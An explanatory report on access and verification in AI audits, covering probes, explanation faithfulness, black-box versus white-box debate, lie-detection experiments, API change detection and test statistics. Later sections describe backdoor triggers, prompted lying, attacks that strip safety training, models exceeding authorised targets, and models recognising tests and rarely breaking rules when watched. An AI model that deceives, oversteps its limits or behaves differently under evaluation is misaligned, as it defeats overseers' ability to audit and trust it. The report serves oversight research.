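# Access and verification in AI governance, and whether explanation methods can supply them

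## What do access and verification mean in AI governance?

AI governance is the processes and structures people use to make, implement and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence. Much of it is work for lawyers, economists and political scientists, but some of its questions require engineering knowledge. A legislator who wants AI-generated images to carry a hidden mark needs to know whether anyone can remove it. A regulator who forbids training on certain data needs a way to find out what data a company used. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) calls this part of the field technical AI governance and defines it as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Such work can show where intervention is needed, give decision-makers better information about their options, or supply the mechanisms that make a rule enforceable.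 It aims to equip the people who oversee AI systems, whereas AI safety research tries to make the systems themselves safer.

### Capacities and targets

Reuel and colleagues arrange the field's open problems on a grid. The rows are capacities, abilities people need to understand and shape how others build and use AI. The columns are targets, the parts of AI production to which a capacity applies. The four targets are data (the collections developers train and test on), compute (chips and the data centres that house them), models and algorithms (the software and what it has learned), and deployment (real-world use, with its outputs and effects). The six capacities are as follows.

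| Capacity | What it covers | An open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating what systems can do and how they affect society | Making tests of a model reliable |
| Access | Interacting with systems and obtaining information about them | Giving third parties access to models |
| Verification | Checking claims about systems | Confirming a stated property of a model |
| Security | Protecting system components from theft, tampering and misuse | Preventing model theft |
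| Operationalisation | Turning principles and laws into technical procedures and standards | Translating governance goals into requirements |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI and its effects develop | Predicting future developments |

Operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring apply across all four targets, while the other capacities raise a different problem at each one. Verification for compute means establishing where an exported chip now is. Access at the deployment stage means letting researchers study logs of people's conversations with a system without compromising those people's privacy. Reuel and colleagues do not present the six capacities as complete or cleanly separate, and they warn that some conflict with each other. Broad access to a system, for instance, may make it harder to keep secure.

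### Access, verification and assessment

Access, in their definition, is the ability to interact with AI systems, "including model internals", and to obtain relevant data and information without unacceptable costs to privacy. This includes facts that interacting with the system might never reveal, such as the contents of a training set. Outsiders want both kinds of access because a developer's assessment of its own product is not independent, and the developer may lack the capacity or incentive to study the product as far as the public interest requires. Developers limit access to protect their intellectual property, the privacy of people who appear in the data, their legal position and the safety of the system.

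Verification is the ability of developers or third parties to check claims about a system's development, behaviour, capabilities and safety. Unlike assessment, it always starts from a specific claim. Reuel and colleagues give the example of an auditor, who is doing assessment when trying to discover what data a model was trained on, and verification when checking a developer's claim to have trained a given model on a given dataset. Even extensive assessment can leave such a claim unverified. A regulator may inspect a dataset and find no copyrighted books in it, but must still check that the developer trained the model on that dataset and not a different one.

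Usage varies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for the open-ended measuring of a system's properties and "assessment" to cover both evaluation and verification. But both papers use "verification" to mean confirming whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power used in a training run.

Neither access nor verification guarantees the other. An auditor with a complete copy of a model may still be unable to verify a claim about its behaviour, because mathematical proof methods are too complex to apply to the largest models. Conversely, cryptographers are working on ways for a developer to prove a claim about a model while keeping the model secret.

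### What an auditor can see

The levels of access follow from how a language model works. Training sets the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. The model uses these weights to process text through many layers of calculation, and the intermediate results are called activations. The last layer produces a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A developer can give an auditor access to the weights, the activations or the probabilities, or only to the finished text.

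Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took the names for three levels of access from software testing and added a fourth level, outside-the-box access, which covers information about how a developer built and deployed the model.

| Level of access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The power to send inputs and read outputs | Running test questions; hunting by hand for prompts that draw harmful answers |
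| Grey-box | In addition, some internal quantities, such as the probabilities of output words | Searching for such prompts with the probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients (how a small change in one number would alter the result); the ability to train the model further | Studying the mechanism behind a behaviour; retraining the model to bring out dormant abilities |
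| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, deployment details, internal test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a decision during development |

Each level of access from black-box to white-box includes the ones before it, so an auditor with white-box access can do anything that black-box access allows. Outside-the-box access is independent of these levels, so an auditor may receive either the training records or the weights without the other. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy its weights. They consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit, though researchers disagree about this.

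Researchers define these terms differently. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Brundage and colleagues count seeing that reasoning as grey-box access, whereas Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, include it in black-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after something has gone wrong, "grey-box" means that the investigator has the logs, the prompts and a record of the tools an AI agent used, but cannot see the model's internals. Casper and colleagues class training data as outside-the-box information, while Brundage and colleagues include it in white-box access. Readers therefore learn little from the phrase "grey-box access" in an audit report unless the report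 also lists what the auditors saw. Charnock and colleagues also treat the number of days an evaluator gets with a model as a separate aspect of access.

### Probes

A probe can work at several of these levels, which makes it useful for comparing them. It is a small classifier trained to estimate a property from whatever the auditor can obtain from a model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe a probe as a function *h* that takes the available information *S*, which may be outputs, word probabilities or activations, and returns an estimate *h*(*S*) of the property.

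One case is lie detection. The auditor collects between 100 and 3,000 questions and a language model's replies to them, with each reply labeled as honest or as a lie. The probe learns from part of this collection and is scored on how well it separates lies from honest replies in the rest. At the lowest level of access, the probe gets only the text of the reply. At higher levels it also gets the word probabilities, and then the model's hidden layers, one after another from the output end inward. The probes have 1,200 to 30,000 parameters, while the models they examine have 24 to 72 billion.

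Casper and colleagues suggest another use. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot flatters its users' politics. Sample conversations can reveal flattery, but finding none in them is weak evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to users' political views. The evidence would be stronger if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had professed conservative or liberal views.

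When a probe fails to find a property, the property may still be present, so Goyal and colleagues treat their best scores as a lower bound on what an auditor with the same resources could achieve. Probes also depend on labeled examples, so somebody must already know which replies were lies before a probe can learn to spot them.

### Three families of explanation methods

Unlike a probe, which returns only a result, an explanation method gives an account of why a model produced an output. These methods fall into three families according to what they work from.

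Some explanations require only black-box access, because they are computed from inputs and outputs alone. LIME and SHAP, two widely used techniques, vary the input, record how the output changes, and fit a simple model that imitates the complex one near the original input. If a bank's system rejected a loan application, an auditor could vary the applicant's income, age and postcode, then use the simple model to score each factor's influence on the rejection. This explanation is local, meaning that it concerns one output and holds at most for similar inputs.

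Language models have made possible a kind of explanation that is easier to obtain. Anyone who can query the model can ask why it gave an answer, and it will reply in ordinary prose. This self-explanation may follow the answer or precede it as a chain of thought. It is appealing because people without technical training can read it and ask follow-up questions. But the explanation is also an output of the model, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that it matches the computation behind the answer.

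The remaining family starts from the model's internals. Researchers look for patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts, trace how one pattern influences another, and test the resulting account by altering the activations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from the company's own model, Claude. While Claude was completing a rhyming couplet, the researchers found the concept "rabbit" active before the model began the line that would end in that word. When they subtracted the concept from the model's internal state, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. A newer technique, the natural language autoencoder, uses one component to translate an activation into text and another to try to rebuild the activation from that text. All these methods require white-box access or a developer willing to run them and report the results.

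### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two easily confused qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the output.

A model's explanation of its answer can differ from the computation that produced it. Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths inside the model. One estimates the rough size of the total, the other works out its last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the 1. Both the answer and the arithmetic in the explanation are correct, so the mismatch can't be detected from the exchange alone. The researchers noticed it because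 they could examine the model's internals. They say their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce artefacts, but the process they found is quite unlike the one Claude described.

Mistaking an unfaithful explanation for a model's actual reasoning is harmless when the model is adding numbers. Jacovi and Goldberg, by contrast, describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may then be the worst case, because legal consequences depend on it and the judge has no reason to doubt it.

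Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility, not whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. People who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Explanations can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that claims to highlight the words behind each answer but actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would perform better, even though the highlights had no connection with how the model reached its answers.

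Faithfulness is also distinct from the correctness of the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can get an answer wrong and still faithfully explain the reasoning behind it, which is what an investigator would want. An explanation can also, in principle, be faithful but unreadable, the opposite of the failure in Claude's sum. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the possibility that the two components of an autoencoder settle on a private code, so that the text preserves the activation perfectly but no human can understand it.

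Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers have to measure faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses prediction as its proxy. An observer predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered question, with and without seeing the model's explanation of its original answer, and a faithful explanation should improve the predictions. The evidence on how well self-explanations do on such tests is mixed. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no method would prove strictly faithful everywhere, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for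 a given model, task or range of inputs.

### The claim that explanations supply both capacities

*A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues, 2025) connects explanation methods to the grid of capacities. Its four authors work at the National Research Council Canada and wrote it on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute for a July 2025 workshop on technical AI governance. They study the plain-language explanations that a generative model writes in response to a prompt. They conclude that their taxonomy of these explanations supports access, because people can question a system in ordinary language "without needing internal model access", and verification, because it helps designers produce explanations that back up statements about how the system behaves.

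Older explanation methods mostly served developers who wanted to debug their systems, and most of their output was of little use to auditors or policymakers. Nejadgholi and colleagues distinguish five audiences, from the people who create a system to the examiners who investigate it, and propose a different kind of explanation for each. An explanation for examiners should show whether a decision complied with policy and whether the system reached it in a valid way, with reasoning steps that the examiners can trace.

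The paper offers a taxonomy of explanations and one example prompt. The taxonomy covers an explanation's context, its generation and presentation, and its evaluation, for which the paper lists 15 desirable properties. The prompt instructs OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for anomalies in drone images and explain them to the drone's operator. Given a picture of a bus standing across a roundabout, the model reported an anomaly, described how traffic normally circulates, pointed out that the bus was blocking the lanes, and put its confidence at "High". The explanation reads well, but the paper does not test whether those considerations determined the model's verdict, and it leaves experiments on using the taxonomy to future work.

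The paper acknowledges that every audience needs faithful explanations and that explanations of this type tend to favour plausibility, but it places the task of guaranteeing faithfulness "beyond the scope of this study". This is a large omission for verification, because a text can support a claim about how a system reached a decision only to the extent that it reflects how the system reached it. The arithmetic example shows that fluency does not indicate whether a text does this. The paper also covers only local explanations, which narrows its claim further. Suppose the drone's supplier states that the system never flags a vehicle because of its markings. That statement concerns every picture the drone will ever take, and an explanation of one picture is at most a single piece of evidence for it.

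The claim about access concerns only part of what Reuel and colleagues mean by the word. Their definition includes model internals, which Nejadgholi and colleagues explicitly do without, and data and information about the system, which a model's explanation of one decision does not contain. The remaining part is interaction through prompts and replies. An auditor who can ask a model for an explanation already has black-box access to it, and a person who only receives the explanation from whoever runs the system has less than that. Explanations could still be useful if they let an auditor learn more from each query, or if they let people take part who could not interpret a table of activations.

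## How much can an auditor learn without seeing inside the model?

How much an explanation could help an auditor with black-box access depends on what the auditor can already learn from inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues argue that this is too little, and that black-box audits can mislead the people who rely on them. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call black-box access the necessary minimum and say it has some advantages that deeper access lacks. In experiments from November 2026 that bear on both positions, the value of seeing inside a model varied greatly with what the auditor was looking for.

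### The case against relying on queries

A language model accepts so many possible inputs that auditors can test only a tiny fraction of them, so they have to guess which ones will reveal a problem. Some of those inputs are almost impossible to guess. A backdoor, for example, is a behaviour that somebody has trained a model to show only when the input contains a particular trigger, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, guarantee that there are none.

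The result also depends on which questions the auditor asks. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning. A developer who knows the test questions can change how the model answers them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues worry that a weak audit does harm by creating unjustified trust in a system and discouraging closer scrutiny.

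Black-box audits also give developers little help in fixing the problems they find. An auditor who gets a harmful reply from a chatbot can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or in a filter that should have blocked the reply, since the interface shows only their combined output. The developer can train the model on the failing examples, but this may leave the cause in place. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers almost entirely removed the safety training of large language models by training them further on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who can trace a flaw to particular components can tell the developer more precisely what to repair.

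White-box access also makes the search for failures more efficient. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer. People without such access often compute an attack on a model whose weights are public and then try it on the closed one, which has worked against GPT-4 and Claude 2. An auditor with the weights can also alter the activations directly or retrain the model to look for dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues concede that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks on language models. They want to add white-box methods because these find different kinds of failures, such as those triggered by apparent gibberish that no human tester would think of typing.

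Developers object that deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could get de facto white-box access through an interface, or could develop tests on a mock model for the developer to run on the real one. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. The interface is the least settled option because some combinations of internal numbers would let an outsider reconstruct the weights, and nobody has yet designed an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for a full audit.

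### Black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur compare four things that a developer could open to an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its weights, and the trained model. An auditor can find bad decisions in documents and data. Around 2017, for instance, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally amplified emotional content. An auditor who had seen that weighting could have asked the company to justify it. But the same data, procedure or architecture can produce models that behave very differently, so an auditor can't learn from any of these precisely how the finished product behaves. The auditor needs access to the trained model for that. The weakest form of such access is sending the model queries, which Cen and Alur compare to crash-testing a car without inspecting its components.

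They see several advantages in the crash test. It reveals little about trade secrets or private data. Auditors can run it before release and on situations that have not yet come up. The same test works on many different systems and still works after a developer changes the architecture. Software is also easier to test this way than people are. To audit a firm's human recruiters, somebody would have to gather them all and give them the same applications, and the recruiters could hide their real preferences while being watched.

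Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice, but this holds only if the auditor queries the same system the public uses and the operator passes on its real answers. They list protection against manipulation among the unsolved problems.

To decide when queries are enough, they treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor writes the requirement as a function *g* of the system *f*, defined so that the system complies when *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. Take a hiring tool that may select applicants from two groups at rates differing by at most η. If *f*(*x*) is 1 when the tool selects applicant *x* and 0 when it does not, and E stands for an average over applicants, then

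*g*(*f*) = | E[*f*(*x*) | group 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | group 2] | − η.

The auditor then chooses a starting presumption, such as compliance, and a tolerable rate of false alarms. The auditor must also make some assumptions, for example about who applies for the jobs. After that, the auditor can use statistics to work out what evidence the audit needs. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, concerns selection rates of this kind. Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access in that case, provided the auditor knows the population on which to test the tool.

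An auditor's starting presumption matters as much as its access. If the auditor presumes compliance, an employer benefits from handing over as little data as possible, because thin evidence can't overturn the presumption. If the auditor presumes a violation, the employer has a reason to supply evidence. Local Law 144 calls for "statistically significant" audits without settling which presumption applies. This requirement is odd if compliance is presumed, because a test can reject a presumption with statistical significance but can't confirm one.

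The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is not always sufficient. It reveals nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices, and they cite Casper and colleagues' point that deeper access can give an auditor more information about how to correct a fault. Casper and colleagues say that being able to query a system is useful, and that even white-box and outside-the-box access cannot make an audit rigorous without well-designed institutions. The two papers differ over the default level of access. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit calls for a high level of scrutiny, while Cen and Alur would start from queries and add access where the test requires it.

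### Measuring what access is worth

Cen is also one of the three researchers behind the November 2026 experiments. Goyal and colleagues observed that the debate over access leaves out two other limits on an auditor, data and computing power. They varied all three together. Access ranged from the model's output alone, to its raw scores or word probabilities, to its hidden layers (the layers of calculation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. They measured data by the number of queries and computing power by the number of parameters in the auditor's probe.

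After training and scoring probes for every combination of the three, the researchers drew level curves that join the combinations giving equally good audits, like contour lines on a map. Where a curve slopes between access and data, an auditor can make up for having less of one with more of the other. Extra access makes no difference where the curve runs parallel to the access axis. Drawing these curves requires full access to the models and knowledge of the right answers, so researchers need to do it in a laboratory. Their results could then guide audits with limited access.

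For two of their three tasks, the score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. A probe that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

| Task | More access | More data | A larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Cut the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, for probes of 10,000 parameters or more | Cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
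| Detecting false reports by a developer | Raised the AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69, averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes | Helped up to about 100 queries per model, but only with more than the bare output | Rarely helped |
| Detecting lies by a language model | First hidden layer added 0.13 to the AUROC, each later one 0.01 or less | Added about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Added at most 0.035, with 3,000 transcripts |

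### Fairness gaps

In the first task, the auditor estimates the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding or penalising unequal treatment to produce a wide range of gaps, and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With 100 queries and a large probe, the auditor could estimate the gap accurately from the predictions alone, and seeing inside the model added little.

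This is to be expected, because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor can estimate it without seeing inside the model, and can make the estimate more precise by collecting more cases. If the auditor compares the averages, with half of *n* queries going to each group, the standard error of the estimate (the typical size of its random error) is at most 1/√*n*. This limit is 0.10 for a hundred queries and 0.01 for ten thousand.

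### False reports by the developer

In the second task, the auditor asks how the model classifies one input, but the developer cheats by running a different input and reporting that result. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers. They chose substitutes that the model classified the opposite way with similar confidence, and that otherwise resembled the original inputs as closely as possible.

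Given only the reported verdict, the probe stayed at 0.50 regardless of its size or how many queries the auditor had made. A bare "yes" or "no" contains no information about the input that produced it. To notice a wrong verdict, the auditor would already need to know how the model treats that input, which is what the auditor was trying to find out. On average across data amounts and probe sizes, the raw score behind the verdict added 0.08, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it still carries details of the input that later layers have discarded.

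The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a simpler version of the experiment, the researchers swapped in the nearest input that received the opposite verdict, without matching the model's confidence. Such inputs lie close to the model's dividing line, so their raw scores were suspiciously near zero, and an auditor who could see those scores caught the cheating almost every time. A more determined developer might invent the activations too. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than flipping a verdict, but they did not test it, since every activation in their data came from a real run on the substitute input. Their probe also judged each response separately. An auditor who compared many answers from the same model might notice inconsistencies between them.

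### Lies by a language model

The third task, lie detection, is closest to the audits people have in mind for current AI systems. The labeled replies came from four language models and the Liars' Bench dataset. In the training portion, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and instructions hidden from the user tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. When told to deceive, Meta's Llama said it was false that Bishkek is the name of a city and described Bishkek as a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. A false reply counts as a lie only if the model gets the statement right under neutral conditions. The probe received the question and the reply but not the hidden instructions.

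On average, 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layer gave an AUROC of 0.90, while 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.92. Adding one layer therefore helped more than increasing the data thirtyfold. The 0.90 result used word probabilities, which many services do not reveal, and the text alone gave an average of 0.86. Results also differed widely between models, as these figures for the largest probe show.

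| Model | Text only, 3,000 transcripts | With word probabilities, 3,000 transcripts | With one hidden layer as well, 100 transcripts | With one hidden layer as well, 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24 billion parameters) | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma (27 billion) | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama (70 billion) | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen (72 billion) | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

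For Qwen, no amount of data in the experiment made up for lacking access to the layer. For Gemma, access to the layer and the larger set of transcripts worked equally well, and for Mistral the larger set worked better. A regulator who based an access requirement on one of these models could easily get it wrong for another.

A false reply is a lie only if the model had the correct information, so the same sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. The text can give hints, but it doesn't show what the model would otherwise have answered, which helps explain why examining the model's internals is so valuable.

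Black-box access may achieve more than the low scores for text suggest. The probe received the text as a compressed count of its words, without their order, and had no information about geography. An auditor with an encyclopedia could catch the lie about Bishkek. An auditor who can query the model can also repeat the question in neutral terms and compare the answers, which the probe could not do. Liars' Bench used this method to establish what each model believed, so its labels rest on black-box access. The method fails against a model that lies consistently. Goyal and colleagues list the freedom to choose queries based on earlier answers among several resources that future studies could add.

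### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

The near-perfect scores are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested their probes, without retraining, on three other kinds. In the first, a user states a harmful purpose and asks whether the model knows the answer to a dangerous question, and the model denies knowledge it has shown elsewhere. In the second, the model picks a different answer from its usual one when responding to such a user. In the third, the model describes its character as the opposite of what it usually says. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones.

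When the lie consisted of choosing a different answer, probes with full access did no better than guessing, scoring 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral. Probes with only the text and the word probabilities scored higher, at 0.57 and 0.56. For probes that used hidden layers, going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028. On Qwen, however, full access raised the score for denials of knowledge from 0.63 to 0.87.

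A likely reason is that the probes learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive, which was present in the training transcripts, rather than lying in general. On Llama they did best on the false self-descriptions, where the hidden instructions could also tell the model to lie. This weakens the case that access to internals is enough on its own. An auditor could see every layer, build a detector that scores 0.99 in testing, and still miss the lies that matter most, because nobody has yet collected labelled examples of them. But a simple probe is only one way to use a model's internals, and some other interpretability methods do not need such examples.

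### How far the results reach

Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and synthetic data, so their results are weak evidence of how large the effects would be in a commercial system. The third used full-sized language models, but tested them on a benchmark of short, artificial exchanges. The researchers repeated every combination 64 times, and their level curves show the best of those runs on the test data, which overstates typical performance. The averages for lie detection are lower but show the same broad pattern.

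The experiments also used essentially one probe design. For lie detection, the researchers compared it with logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, which did about as well at almost every level of access, so the benefit of seeing the first hidden layer is less likely to be a quirk of the probe. Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. The fairness results support Cen and Alur's view that black-box access can suffice when a law concerns outcomes. In the other two tasks, an auditor who saw only outputs was at a clear disadvantage, as Casper and colleagues would predict, although access to one or two layers often provided much of the benefit of fuller access.

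### When the model behind the interface changes

In these experiments the models stayed fixed and the researchers knew which one they were examining. An auditor who queries a commercial service over the internet cannot be sure of either. The company may update the model, change its hidden instructions, or replace it with a compressed version that is cheaper to run. In 2025 the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions on three occasions, which its developer attributed to rogue employees or a faulty update. In the same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to one model. An audit describes the system that answered during the test, and a regulator who relies on it later assumes that the system has not changed.

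Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often that assumption fails. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" to a service, asked for one token (a word or fragment of a word), and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary even when the model hasn't changed, because each result depends slightly on which other requests the hardware is processing at the same time. The researchers therefore compared averages over many requests. In laboratory tests the method could detect a single step of additional training, and at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a year of hourly checks would cost about 14 cents.

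Researchers followed 189 model services from 10 companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. The rate varied widely, and the 19 services run by OpenAI showed none. Almost all the suspected changes affected models with public weights, where users might expect the most stability. The researchers could not confirm the changes independently. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

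This method needs word probabilities, but only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, supplied them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. It depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Near zero, the software almost always picks the likeliest token, so a small change in the model usually leaves the output as it was. But if two or more tokens tie for first place, the output varies from one request to the next, and even a tiny change in the model breaks the tie. As the temperature falls to zero, the signal that a small change produces, relative to the noise, grows without limit for almost any change if there is a tie, and shrinks to nothing if there isn't.

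Such inputs are easy to find. The researchers sent random inputs three times each and kept those that drew more than one answer, which took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial services. An auditor can repeat the same inputs later and see whether the mixture of answers has shifted. A shift shows that something has changed, but not whether it was the model, its instructions or the hardware. The auditor has to repeat the audit to learn whether the earlier findings still hold.

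An auditor who can detect that a model has changed may still not know which model was there to begin with. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, present a test of whether a service behaves like the model it is supposed to be running. They designed its queries to look like ordinary traffic, because a dishonest company that recognised a test could send it to the genuine model and everyone else to a cheaper one. The test compares the service with an authentic copy of the model on the auditor's own machine. Anyone with the hardware can run such a copy if the model's weights are public, but only the developer can supply one if the model is closed. Without a copy, the auditor has to take the developer's word for which model is answering.

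## What does it take to verify a claim about how a model behaves?

Once an auditor knows which model is answering, they must check what the developer claims about it. The difficulty depends on the form of the claim. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that handles its customers' email. The company may claim that the agent can summarise a long email thread, that it writes to the wrong person in fewer than one task in 10,000, or that it has no hidden objective, meaning an aim it pursues without its users' knowledge.

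| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: the model can do something | The agent can summarise a long exchange | One clear success |
| Rate: the model fails less often than a stated limit | It misdirects fewer than one email in 10,000 | A large enough sample of tests, given two assumptions |
| Absence: the model lacks a property altogether | It has no hidden objective | One counterexample refutes it, but clean tests alone don't prove it |

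It is easier to verify that a model can do something than that it can't. A single working recipe from a model would prove that it can help somebody make a toxin. But if an auditor asks for a recipe and gets none, the model may lack the ability, or the auditor may have asked in the wrong way.

### How many clean tests a rate claim needs

Let *p* be the probability that the model fails on any one task. If the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By the usual convention, the auditor rules out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate still standing is the solution of

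(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Independent tests without a failure | Failure rate is below about |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
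| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The email company therefore needs about 30,000 tests with no failures. If one test fails, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the company needs roughly 47,000 tests in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim.

At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a service with 100 million queries a day would fail 10,000 times a day. To show that a service of that size fails less than once a day, an auditor would need 300 million tests without a failure, equal to three days of its traffic.

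Developers can test a model on tens of thousands of tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If a model had no failures on that many independent tasks, its failure rate would be below about one in 18,000. Astra did have some failures, though it drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a different test, OpenAI gave the models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond their authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. A 0% result is more reassuring when it comes from more cases, since no failures in 100 cases would still be compatible with a rate of almost 3%.

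### Tests that resemble real use

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble a random sample of real use. Thirty thousand rewordings of one request are far from independent, so an auditor may learn little more from them than from a handful of varied requests. Real use also changes as people find new purposes for a product, so a representative sample may be out of date within months.

Developers often choose not to sample at random. OpenAI built some of its safety tests from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such tests can still put an upper limit on the real rate of a failure if they provoke it more often than real use does. But the auditor needs reason to believe this holds for the failure in question. Aggressive prompts may provoke insults more often than ordinary conversation does without revealing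 anything about the mistakes the model makes with polite customers.

### Models that can recognise a test

The second assumption is that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in real use. This can fail if the model detects signs that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness", a term that need not imply consciousness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model whether each record came from a test. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where random guessing would score 0.5. Among the models tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest. The experiment did not measure how often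 models make this distinction unprompted, or whether they then act differently.

A model's recognition that it is being tested can affect the test's result. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research on covert rule-breaking. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, covert actions became more frequent, and when they introduced such reasoning, covert actions became rarer. The paper also cites Anthropic's work with natural language autoencoders, whose translations of a model's activations suggested that it recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a standard programming benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

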